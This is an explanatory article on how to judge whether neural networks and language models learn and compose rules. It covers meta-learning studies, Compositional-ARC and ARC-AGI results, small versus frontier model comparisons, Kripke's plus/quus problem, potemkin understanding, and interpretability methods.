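If "florp" means "reverse" throughout training, a model can store that meaning in its weights and ignore any examples in the prompt. Meta-learning for compositionality prevents this by changing the rules from one training episode to the next. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used this method to train a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes.

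For each episode, a program generates a small language. Four made-up words each stand for a coloured circle, and three others repeat or rearrange what the words around them produce. The network receives up to 14 worked examples and a new instruction. If "dax" gives a red circle, "dax fep" gives three red circles and "wif" gives a green one, then "wif fep" should give three green circles. In the next episode "fep" may mean something else, so the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to work out the words from the examples and combine them. As an extra exercise, it has to reproduce the answers to the worked examples.

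Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a language that matched none of the training languages, even with its words and colours exchanged. The network from the best of ten training runs got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% right when it picked answers at random according to its own probabilities. Twenty-five people got 80.7% right on the same test. The 82.4% score is close to the human score partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate.

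The method also worked on SCAN's "jump" test. A transformer got 0.7% of the commands right with ordinary training and 99.8% with meta-learning. Lake and Baroni created the episodes by swapping the meanings of words of the same type. This more or less trains the network to treat one verb like another, which is a large part of what the test was meant to check. The network got none of SCAN's long commands right. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the question differs from that episode's worked examples. It does not prepare a network for kinds of episode it was never trained on.

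### Compositional-ARC

Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to coloured grids. In each episode of Compositional-ARC, one change depends on an object's shape, one on its colour and one on whether a second object is present. For example, L-shaped objects might move down a cell, green objects might flip, and any object that shares the grid with a certain grey shape might grow upwards. A green L would then move down and flip, and a green L that shares the grid with the grey shape would also grow upwards.

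The model receives 12 worked examples, six with a single change and six with two. The question requires all three changes together, which no example shows. The five kinds of change (moving, rotating, flipping, growing and changing colour) give ten possible sets of three. Training used eight of these sets, and the test used the other two ("move, rotate and grow" and "move, flip and grow"). Every pair within those two sets also occurs in one of the training sets, so only the full combination is new.

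In an easier condition, the model sees three worked examples of the exact combination the question requires. It still has to infer the change but doesn't have to assemble it from parts.

Two of the larger models in the comparison came from the team that won the 2024 ARC Prize, a contest based on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is a collection of grid puzzles, devised by François Chollet, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The team had fine-tuned both models on such puzzles. The table gives the percentage of answers in which all 100 cells were right.

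| Model | Examples show the full combination | Examples show single changes and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08 | 2.66 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.04 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3B, adapted to ARC | 85.85 | 0.87 |
| The same, with test-time training | Not tested | 73.70 |
| Mistral 8B, adapted to ARC | 95.71 | 0.70 |
| The same, with test-time training | Not tested | 78.20 |
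| Small model (5.7 million weights) | 99.92 | 78.26 |

The small model's 78.26% comes from one way of dividing the ten sets. It averaged 86.7% over four divisions, and it scored 88.1% on a version with more directions, distances and colours.

Mondorf and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. The average fell from 86.7% to 69.1% without the exercise of reproducing the worked examples, to 75.3% without examples of single changes, and to 21.0% without examples of pairs, with large differences between the four divisions. The high scores are therefore mainly evidence that the model can build triples from pairs, since it was much worse at building them from single changes.

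They also trained a similar network on rules that stayed the same throughout. It got over 99% of its training items right and none of the new combinations. This suggests that changing the rules was important, but the network had only 1,260 training items, compared with 82,908 episodes for the other model. The experiment can't separate the effect of changing the rules from that of more data.

The models also failed in different ways. The next table shows the percentage of each model's errors that fell into the three largest categories. A "wrong shape" matches neither the correct answer nor any answer that leaves out a change.

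| Model | Applied one change | Applied two changes | Wrong shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 8 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 22 | 58 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 31 | 13 | 49 |
| Mistral 8B | 53 | 29 | 17 |
| Mistral 8B with test-time training | 5 | 72 | 8 |
| Small model | 4 | 9 | 71 |

The last two models have almost the same accuracy, but Mistral usually leaves out one of the three changes, while the small model usually draws a shape that doesn't match any partial answer. Every model got the colours right at least 97% of the time, but this means little because neither held-out combination changes an object's colour.

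### The effect of test-time training

The Mistral model is the most informative comparison. It scored 95.71% in the easier condition, which shows that it could read the grids, infer a change from examples and draw the result, but only 0.70% when it had to assemble the change from parts. Mondorf and colleagues then fine-tuned it briefly on the worked examples that came with the test episodes. Its accuracy rose to 78.20%, although these examples contain only single changes and pairs, never the three-way combination.

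A model of this kind may therefore have scored below 1% because it misread the task, rather than because it was unable to combine the changes. The worked examples in an ordinary ARC-AGI puzzle all follow one rule, but those in Compositional-ARC show six different changes or pairs of changes, and the features of the object determine which applies. A model used to ARC-AGI might well pick out one change and apply it, as Mistral did in more than half of its errors.

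The near tie with the small model is less informative. Mistral's system generates several candidate answers from rotated and recoloured versions of the puzzle and chooses among them. Its test-time training also used 48 altered copies of every example, and the 8,546 test episodes contain over 100,000 examples. If a single training run covered them all, the model had a lot of practice with the format. GPT-4o, Gemini and o3-mini didn't get this practice, so we can't tell from their scores how well they would have done with it.

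### What the prompts explained

In the prompt, Mondorf and colleagues told the general models that the first six examples showed single changes, which depended on colour, shape or an additional object, and that the other six applied several changes at once. They added that the model would have to "further combine" the changes for the final grid.

The prompt described the changes to a shape as simultaneous and did not specify the order in which to apply them. Rotating a shape clockwise and then extending it to the left gives a different result from extending it first. Both held-out combinations include growth along with a rotation or a flip, so the order often matters, and each pair of changes had only two worked examples. The small model could learn such conventions over 82,908 episodes, while GPT-4o had to guess them from a dozen examples. This could explain some of GPT-4o's wrong shapes,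 though the error categories are too broad to confirm it.

The prompt also told the models to return only the final grid, so GPT-4o and Gemini had to write out 100 cells without first working through the problem in text. o3-mini is a reasoning model and could do this before answering, but Mondorf and colleagues used its low-effort setting to save money. It beat the other two by a wide margin in the easier condition but did slightly worse than both in the harder one, so a little reasoning was not enough for the harder problems.

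### Which way each difference pushes the result

Most of the differences in Compositional-ARC favour the small model.

| Difference | In Compositional-ARC | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with the format and this kind of combination | The small model trained on 82,908 episodes; the general models saw 12 examples | Small model |
| Input | The small model received blocks of four cells with row and column positions; the general models received lists of numbers | Probably the small model |
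| Tuning | The researchers tried 25 configurations of the small model and wrote one standard prompt | Small model |
| Reasoning | The general models had to return only a grid, and o3-mini ran at low effort | Small model |
| Tools | The general models could not run code | Small model |
| Attempts | The general models gave one answer; the ARC-adapted models chose among several | ARC-adapted models |
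| Invalid answers | The researchers left them out of the accuracy figures | General models, slightly |
| Date | The general models date from August 2024 to early 2025 | Small model |

The input format is probably not the main cause of the gap. Adding pictures of the grids lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini. The ARC-adapted models scored below 1% without further training, even though they had a tokeniser designed for grids.

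The researchers chose the best configuration using validation episodes that contained the same kinds of held-out combination as the test, which could have tailored the small model to those combinations. This probably made little difference, since the same configuration did better on average when they held out other combinations.

Leaving out invalid answers hardly matters here. GPT-4o gave a valid answer only 77% of the time when it also received pictures, but counting the rest as wrong would lower its score only from 0.86% to 0.66%. In a test with higher scores, leaving out invalid answers could change the ranking.

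A frontier model can also have an unfair advantage if it has already seen the supposedly new rule. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the contest, found a sign of this in Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a puzzle, the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. ARC Prize infers that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It warns that even a private test can lose its value this way if its puzzles are too similar to the public ones.

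These biases have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Testers can give a large model more practice, but they can't remove a rule from its training data.

### An earlier comparison on the same compositions

*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) trained one model and prompted others on the same tasks. In one task, the model receives a row of words. It looks at the last two letters of a word, finds the word that begins with those letters, writes down that word's right-hand neighbour and repeats. Misleading matches among the neighbours make the task easy to get wrong.

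They trained a transformer with 150 million weights from scratch on this task and on its components, such as copying words and following the matches. It learned all the components but needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as for all the components together. With 300,000 examples it still scored 0%. Training on the components as well gave no significant benefit, so the model probably learned the full task from scratch instead of combining the components it had learned. By contrast, a simple search program with the components built in as operations learned the task from a single example.

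GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro also scored 0% when given eight worked examples in a prompt. Descriptions of the task and step-by-step solutions didn't help. GPT-4 reached 19% when it could write and run code. On a related task, it scored 6% with examples alone and 42% with a prompt that included a hand-written procedure.

The trained model's final score was 100 points higher than GPT-4's, but after 300,000 examples it was still doing no better than GPT-4 did after eight. The result also changed with OpenAI's next-generation model, o1-preview, which could not work out the task from examples alone but scored 70% when Thomm and colleagues described the procedure and asked it to work step by step.

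### Very small models on ARC-AGI

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which attracted much attention in June 2025, has only 27 million weights. Its developers reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, which the organisation considered impressive for its size, and 2% on 120 puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2.

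ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to see where the score came from. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of the original model, which alternates between a slow planning module and a fast working module. The developers had credited this design for the score, but letting the model revise its answer contributed much more. One round of revision added 13 points, and training with up to eight passes instead of one doubled the score.

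The most important finding was that most of HRM's performance came from training on the worked examples of the test puzzles. HRM had trained on the examples of 960 puzzles, including the 400 it would be tested on. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. This is legitimate because the answers to the test questions stayed hidden, but it is a form of test-time training.

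When HRM answers, it receives only the input grid and an identifier for the puzzle, not the worked examples. It relies on what it learned about that identifier in training, so it can't attempt a puzzle it has not trained on. A prompted frontier model receives the same worked examples as text, and its weights stay fixed. A comparison of the two therefore mostly measures the difference between two ways of learning from a few examples, and less the effect of size.

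The Tiny Recursive Model, which builds on HRM, has 7 million weights. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) point out that the original results left unclear whether this performance came from the model's design, its test-time computation or task-specific knowledge. They examined the released model and drew attention to one part of the test-time computation, in which the model answers many altered versions of a puzzle and a majority vote decides the result. A frontier model that gives a single answer does not benefit from such a vote.

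### Where frontier models stand on ARC-AGI

Larger systems have since scored far higher. In the next table, HRM's score comes from ARC Prize's analysis of that model, and the other 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's review of the year. For 2026, GPT-5.5's score comes from There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* page, and the contest result comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| System | Year | ARC-AGI-2 score |
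|---|---|---|
| HRM (27 million weights) | 2025 | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (7 million weights) | 2025 | 8% |
| Winner of the 2025 contest | 2025 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a program that refines its answers | 2025 | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 85.0% |
| Winner of the 2026 contest | 2026 | 91.25% |

The systems were not all tested on the same puzzles or under the same computing limits, so small differences between their results mean little. The large differences show how quickly a comparison goes out of date, since a small model that beats "frontier models" from early 2025 may lose to their successors a year later. Specialised systems remain competitive, however. Four teams passed 85% in 2026 with contest entries that run offline under strict computing limits.

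ARC-AGI-3, a newer version, consists of small interactive environments with no stated rules or goal. The Decoder reported that the record score rose from 7.8%, set by GPT-5.6 Sol, to 30.2%, set by Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That last figure depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember between steps. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100% with a harness of this type. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, whereas the other type preserves the model's reasoning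 and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

So changing only the harness made a 37-point difference. Chollet would allow general settings available to every customer and forbid harnesses built for the benchmark. He told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies' models creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The same standard would suit comparisons between small and large models, where the settings usually differ far more.

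### A fairer comparison

A fair experiment would test both models before and after they train on the same episodes.

| Model | Before training on the episodes | After training on the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Should score close to zero, which confirms that the test gives nothing away | What this network can learn from the episodes |
| Large | What a prompt alone can bring out | What the model can do once it has had the same practice |

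The right-hand column gives the fairest comparison, because both models have had the same practice. Any remaining difference comes from their size, design and earlier training. The bottom row shows how much of the large model's initial failure was due to lack of practice. Compositional-ARC comes close to this design, but Mondorf and colleagues did not train a large model on the 82,908 episodes that the small one used.

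Researchers can't always fine-tune a frontier model. They can instead use a strong open model for the bottom row and put several complete episodes, with their final answers, into the frontier model's prompt. These episodes must come from the training combinations, so that they show the model how three changes fit together without revealing the held-out combinations.

The prompt should explain every convention the small model could have learned in training, including the order of the changes and the point around which an object rotates. The large model should be allowed to reason at its highest setting before it gives the grid. Running code should be tested in a separate condition, because solving the task with code is a different achievement. Some questions should also state the three changes outright, to test whether a model can combine them when it doesn't have to infer them. Both models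 should get the same number of attempts, and the trials should be repeated.

Next, the tester should give both models a second task that neither has trained on. *COGITAO* (2026) could supply one. It generates grid tasks by combining 28 transformations in chains of adjustable length, so the tester could choose transformations that were missing from the training episodes. If the trained small model scores 78% on the first task and close to zero on the second, it has learned to combine only a particular set of transformations. A large model that does moderately well on both has the more general ability, even if it scores lower on the first.

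Some small models can't be tested on a second task. Mondorf and colleagues built theirs to read grids of ten by ten cells, so it can't process a string such as "bcde". Researchers should report this as a limit on what the model can do, rather than choose only second tasks that fit its input format.

Finally, researchers should report all the computation used for both models. Training the small model on Compositional-ARC took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, not counting the search for a good configuration. The 25 trial runs in that search made 1,000 passes through the data in total, compared with 300 for the final run.

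Costs per puzzle can mislead in a similar way. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM cost $1.68 per puzzle and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20, but HRM's figure includes all of its training, while the figure for Opus covers only the answers. Charging all of Opus's pre-training to one benchmark would be just as misleading, because that pre-training also lets it do many other tasks.

### What small models can prove

Small models have their own advantages as evidence. A single small network that learns to combine rules refutes the claim that its type of network can't. Lake and Baroni used a small network this way against Fodor and Pylyshyn, and Gray's transformers provide the same kind of evidence against the claim that such networks can only predict from similar examples. The refutation holds even if the small model had more practice than a frontier model, provided its training data did not contain the answers, which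 the researchers can check.

CompressARC goes furthest in this respect. It has 76,000 weights and no pre-training, and it trains from scratch on each puzzle using only that puzzle, so contamination can't explain any of its solutions. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

Researchers can also change a small model's training data or design and train it again. Mondorf and colleagues trained new copies of their model without the single changes or without the pairs, and found that the pairs mattered more. ARC Prize tested HRM's design by replacing it with a plain transformer. Outsiders can't do this with a frontier model, and even its developer would rarely pay for a second full training run to settle such a question.

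A proof of this kind shows that a transformer can learn the ability from thousands of carefully designed episodes, but not whether one trained on ordinary text will do so. A failure to learn is even weaker evidence. Thomm and colleagues' transformer scored 0% after 300,000 examples, and anyone who had stopped training then would have concluded that it could not learn the task.

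## What a score shows about how a model works

Suppose a tester gives a model the definition of X and 100 random strings of 4 to 20 letters, and the model gets every one right. People could draw at least four conclusions from this, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model answered these questions correctly | Its answers, and a program that computes the right ones |
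| It applies X to strings of 4 to 20 letters | A random sample of unseen strings from that range, large enough to limit the error rate |
| It computes X internally | Experiments on the model's internal workings |
| It would apply X in other settings | Tests in those settings, or a well-supported account of how the model works that also covers them |

If the model made mistakes on 3% of strings of 4 to 20 letters, it would get 100 in a row right less than 5% of the time, so its error rate on these strings is probably below 3%. The result is much weaker evidence about strings of 40 letters, and it doesn't show how the model reaches its answers.

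### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke made a more radical version of this point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His example is a person who has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit addition, but they also fit a function called "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 68 plus 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing in the person's past use of "plus" favours either answer. Doing more sums doesn't help, because another version of quus can always be defined that matches addition on all of them and differs only for larger numbers.

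X has the same problem. A model that swaps the first and last letters of strings of up to 20 letters but reverses longer ones would get full marks on the test above.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They reject the reply that training gives a model a general disposition to add, because the evidence fits a disposition to compute quus just as well. Kripke's own answer was that speakers in a community settle which uses are correct by correcting one another. Barman and colleagues object that this doesn't explain what ability produces the correct answers. For string rules, the tester's program already determines what counts as correct at any length, but which function the model computes remains an open question.

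Scientists also have to generalise from finite data. Every measurement of falling objects so far fits a law under which gravity reverses next year, but physicists ignore that law because it adds a complication that no observation supports. A tester can likewise prefer "the model computes X" to "the model computes X up to 20 letters and R after that", because a tester mainly wants to predict what the model will do, and simpler hypotheses have a good record in prediction. This doesn't answer Kripke's question about what a speaker means by "plus". Barman and colleagues distinguish that question from the older doubt about whether the future will resemble the past.

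Neural networks often do behave like quus, which matches addition only up to a limit. Barman and colleagues found that models trained on addition were almost perfect at the lengths they had practised, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer sums. The hypothesis that these models add numbers only up to the trained length is therefore better than the simpler hypothesis that they add numbers of any length. Testers should concentrate on inputs where they have a reason to expect failure, such as those just beyond the longest string in training. If the model does equally well on either side of that length, most of the remaining rival hypotheses are ones we have no reason to believe, like the law of reversing gravity.

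### Forming, applying, composing and iterating a function

Barman and colleagues argue that tests should examine the abilities behind rule-following separately, instead of scoring only final answers. Their first test checks whether a model can form a function. The model reads a word problem about someone who collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and has to write the solution as the formula (a − b − c) × d. It then applies its formula to a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. The researchers used 214 such pairs of problems.

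| Model | Solves the new problem directly | Solves it with its own formula | The same, with the most extreme numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models score almost equally when they solve the problems directly, but they are 15 points apart when they have to write a formula and use it. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas. It got the right answer with 181 of them on ordinary numbers, but with only 90 on extreme ones. Barman and colleagues conclude that a model can form a function without being able to apply it reliably, but the model may just have made more arithmetic mistakes on the extreme numbers. Giving it a calculator would show how much of the drop came from arithmetic.

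To test only whether models could apply a rule, the researchers put the rule in the prompt. The model had to answer questions such as whether three points lie on a line, and show its working. Half of the 500 questions had the answer "yes", so guessing would get about 50% right. Llama 3.1 70B gave a correct answer with sound working 69.0% of the time, and OLMo 2 32B did so 17.6% of the time. Only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had sound working behind nearly all their correct answers. In a test of composing functions, the results depended on the model and on how the researchers divided the problem into parts.

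In the test of iteration, the model added two numbers one digit at a time, applying the same rule to its own previous output. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five digits and 39% with 35. If its chance of getting each digit right had stayed constant, its score would still have fallen to about 48%, so most of the decline doesn't require a change of method. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 82% to zero, where the same calculation predicts 25%, so its accuracy per digit must have got worse.

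Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right, but it wrote out the steps of the prompt's procedure correctly for only 24 of them. The model could already add, so a correct total didn't show that it had followed the procedure. A test of whether a model follows a particular procedure works better if the model can't easily get the result another way.

These are finite tests too, so they can't refute Kripke's sceptic. Their practical advantage is that a model relying on a shortcut has to get the intermediate steps right as well as the answer. The models named here are much less capable than today's best models, and some of the word problems may have been in their training data.

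### Stating a concept and misapplying it

Kripke's argument applies to people as well as to models, yet teachers judge a student's understanding from a short exam. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, think this works because people misunderstand things in only a few, predictable ways. People taught addition don't learn quus by accident, and someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku.

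Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if only people who understand a concept could answer all of them correctly. A model that can misunderstand the concept in ways people don't may pass these questions without understanding it. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it didn't.

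"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is the share of further questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The rate for recognising examples is doubled so that guessing on the yes-or-no questions would score 1, which means the models got about 28% of those questions wrong.

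Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its own example 32% of the time, and o3-mini's did so less than 2% of the time. GPT-4o's errors therefore can't all come from a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept.

No people took the definition test, which is a serious gap. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a blogger points out that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for humans. The blogger also thinks the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The post halves all three averages, but Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the one for recognising examples. They also tested a stricter keystone, which required several correct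 uses of a concept along with its definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

The study shows that the models it tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, could often define a concept that they then misapplied. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to the gap between knowing and doing in AI agents. A correct explanation of a concept doesn't show that a model can apply it. The study has no human scores, so it can't establish that the models' misunderstandings differ from people's.

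### Why failure doesn't prove inability

A wrong answer can also mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish what someone knows (competence) from what they manage to do on a given occasion (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction for machines.

Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, for example, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists avoided this problem by having babies watch puppet shows, and found that they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts can't produce it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short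 phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, found that models had done poorly in an earlier comparison with people because of how the test was run. The comparison used sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cars holds are old", in which "holds" has to agree with "man" although the other two nouns are plural. The models did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, but they had received no instructions or examples, while the people had received 40 practice trials and feedback on every answer.

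Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, with and without a few correct sentences as examples before each question. Without examples, it too did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. With two short examples, it made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight, its error rate was below 10% in all of them. None of the examples had the hardest structure or shared any nouns or verbs with the test. The comparison with people is imperfect because the people did a slightly different task in Italian. Chinchilla's improvement doesn't depend on that comparison, and it shows that the model's score without examples greatly understated what it could do.

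This distinction could be used to excuse any failure, so the tester should name the suspected obstacle, remove it and test again, as Mondorf and colleagues did when they gave the Mistral model practice on worked examples. If a model still fails after the tester has removed every plausible obstacle, as Nim did, the better explanation is that it lacks the ability. Even then, the conclusion applies only to that model, not to every neural network.

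Success on a few chosen questions is equally limited evidence. The exact translation into an invented language that Zimmerman and colleagues found is evidence that a model could produce one, but not that it usually would. Establishing reliability requires a random sample and repeated attempts, because even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* were less consistent than their single-try scores suggested.

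### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

A language model could use both rules and memory, as English speakers do when they add "-ed" to make "jumped" but remember that "go" becomes "went". Tests that separate rules from memory can give the impression that a model must use one or the other.

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) work out mathematically when a simple learner can both apply a rule and memorise facts. Each training example in their model is a long list of random numbers with a label, +1 or −1. For most examples, a hidden rule sets the label by multiplying each number by a fixed weight, adding up the results and taking the sign of the total. The remaining examples, a share ε, get random labels, which stand for isolated facts. Nothing in the training data marks which labels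 are random. The learner has to apply the rule to new examples and also recall the random labels of old ones.

The simplest learner, which can only weigh and add the numbers, can't do both well. If it learned the hidden rule perfectly, it would get half of the random labels wrong. A more flexible learner compares each example with those it has seen, using a formula such as:

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

Here ρ measures how similar two examples are, and is about 1 when an example is compared with itself. The settings μ₁ and μ⋆ control how much each part of the formula counts. For two different random lists of 10,000 numbers, ρ is typically around 0.01, so ρ² is around 0.0001. The ρ² part therefore has almost no effect on new examples but a large effect on examples the learner has already seen. The learner can use the ρ² part to store exceptions and the ρ part to represent the rule.

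Farné and colleagues calculated results for a training set with 10% random labels and about 2.2 times as many examples as each list has entries. With this little data, even the best possible learner would misapply the rule to 20.1% of new examples. At its best setting, one flexible learner came within a quarter of a percentage point of that error rate. It could also recall the random labels almost perfectly while still applying the rule well. Not every flexible learner could do both, so spare capacity alone isn't enough to make it possible.

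This is far from a language model, as Farné and colleagues acknowledge, but it refutes the assumption that a network that memorises can't also have learned the rule. The logic-puzzle experiments of Xie and colleagues support the same conclusion. Evidence that a model remembers some test items is therefore a reason to discount its score on those items, but it doesn't show that the model hasn't learned the rule.

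### What models take from their training data

For real language models, researchers can try to trace an answer back to the documents that influenced it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They used influence functions, which estimate mathematically how an answer would change if the model were trained again without a given document. Actually retraining the model for each document would take far too much computation. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

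The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The researchers found the answer to a mathematical question in these documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, although many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents often included a formula or code for calculating slopes. For the larger model, this was true of all 20 questions. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents, so similar wording probably doesn't explain the pattern.

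Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers. They sampled only a small part of the training data, so documents outside the sample might contain the answers and have more influence. They think this is unlikely for such basic arithmetic, but describe their results as evidence and not proof. They also left out the data used for fine-tuning. The results are evidence against simple recall, but the study didn't test whether the models could apply a rule they hadn't seen in training.

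### Looking inside the model

To find out whether a model computes a rule internally, researchers have to examine the calculations it performs between the question and the answer. They can do this in several ways, which support different conclusions.

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal numbers. Gray used probes on the small transformers that had learned the three-cell XOR rule. The probes couldn't read the correct output after the first of the two layers, but they read it with 98.4% accuracy after the second. This shows where the information is, but a model may contain information that it doesn't use. To check whether the model uses it, researchers can disable part of the model. When Gray switched off the second layer, accuracy fell by 100%. This test is crude, because removing a whole layer can damage everything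 else the layer does.

Causal substitution is more precise. The researcher changes one element and checks whether the output changes as the rule predicts. In the task with pairs of operators, Gray replaced the numbers that identified the second operator with numbers that fitted a different one, and the model named the new operator 77% to 100% of the time. When Gray changed the numbers that identified the first operator, the model still named the second one correctly at least 94% of the time. Gray made these changes to the model's input, but researchers can also make them inside a model by copying internal values from one run into another.

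Circuit extraction aims to describe the whole calculation. For three cells L, C and R, each 0 or 1, XOR is equal to:

L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR

Gray fitted a formula with these terms to two of the successful models and found large values for the terms that multiply cells together, as XOR requires. But a formula of this form can describe any function of three cells, whatever circuit computes it. Gray therefore claims only that the models compute XOR, not that they use a particular circuit.

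With three cells there are only eight patterns, so a tester can check them all and rule out a rule like quus, which differs from the intended one only on untested cases. A tester can't check every case of a rule for strings of any length, but a good account of the circuit could support predictions that a score can't. If the circuit finds the last letter by counting up to 20 positions, the model should fail at 21. An account that makes a testable prediction like this is much more convincing than one that only fits past results. In a large model, though, the circuit that explains short strings may not be the one that handles long strings.

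### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

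Claude can't have recalled this proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. That is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat memorised answers. Lean's rules of logic are public, and a proof combines them with known mathematics and perhaps new ideas. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can combine familiar rules in an original way with some help. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. The proof alone can't show how Claude would handle an unfamiliar rule, such as a swapped meaning.

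A flawless final proof also can't show how reliably Claude follows small rules without a checker. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. If a program such as Lean rejected every wrong step and let the model try again, the model would need only about 1,010 single-step tries to finish. The final proof would be as correct as one the model wrote without a mistake. A tester would also need to see the rejected steps to learn the model's own error rate.
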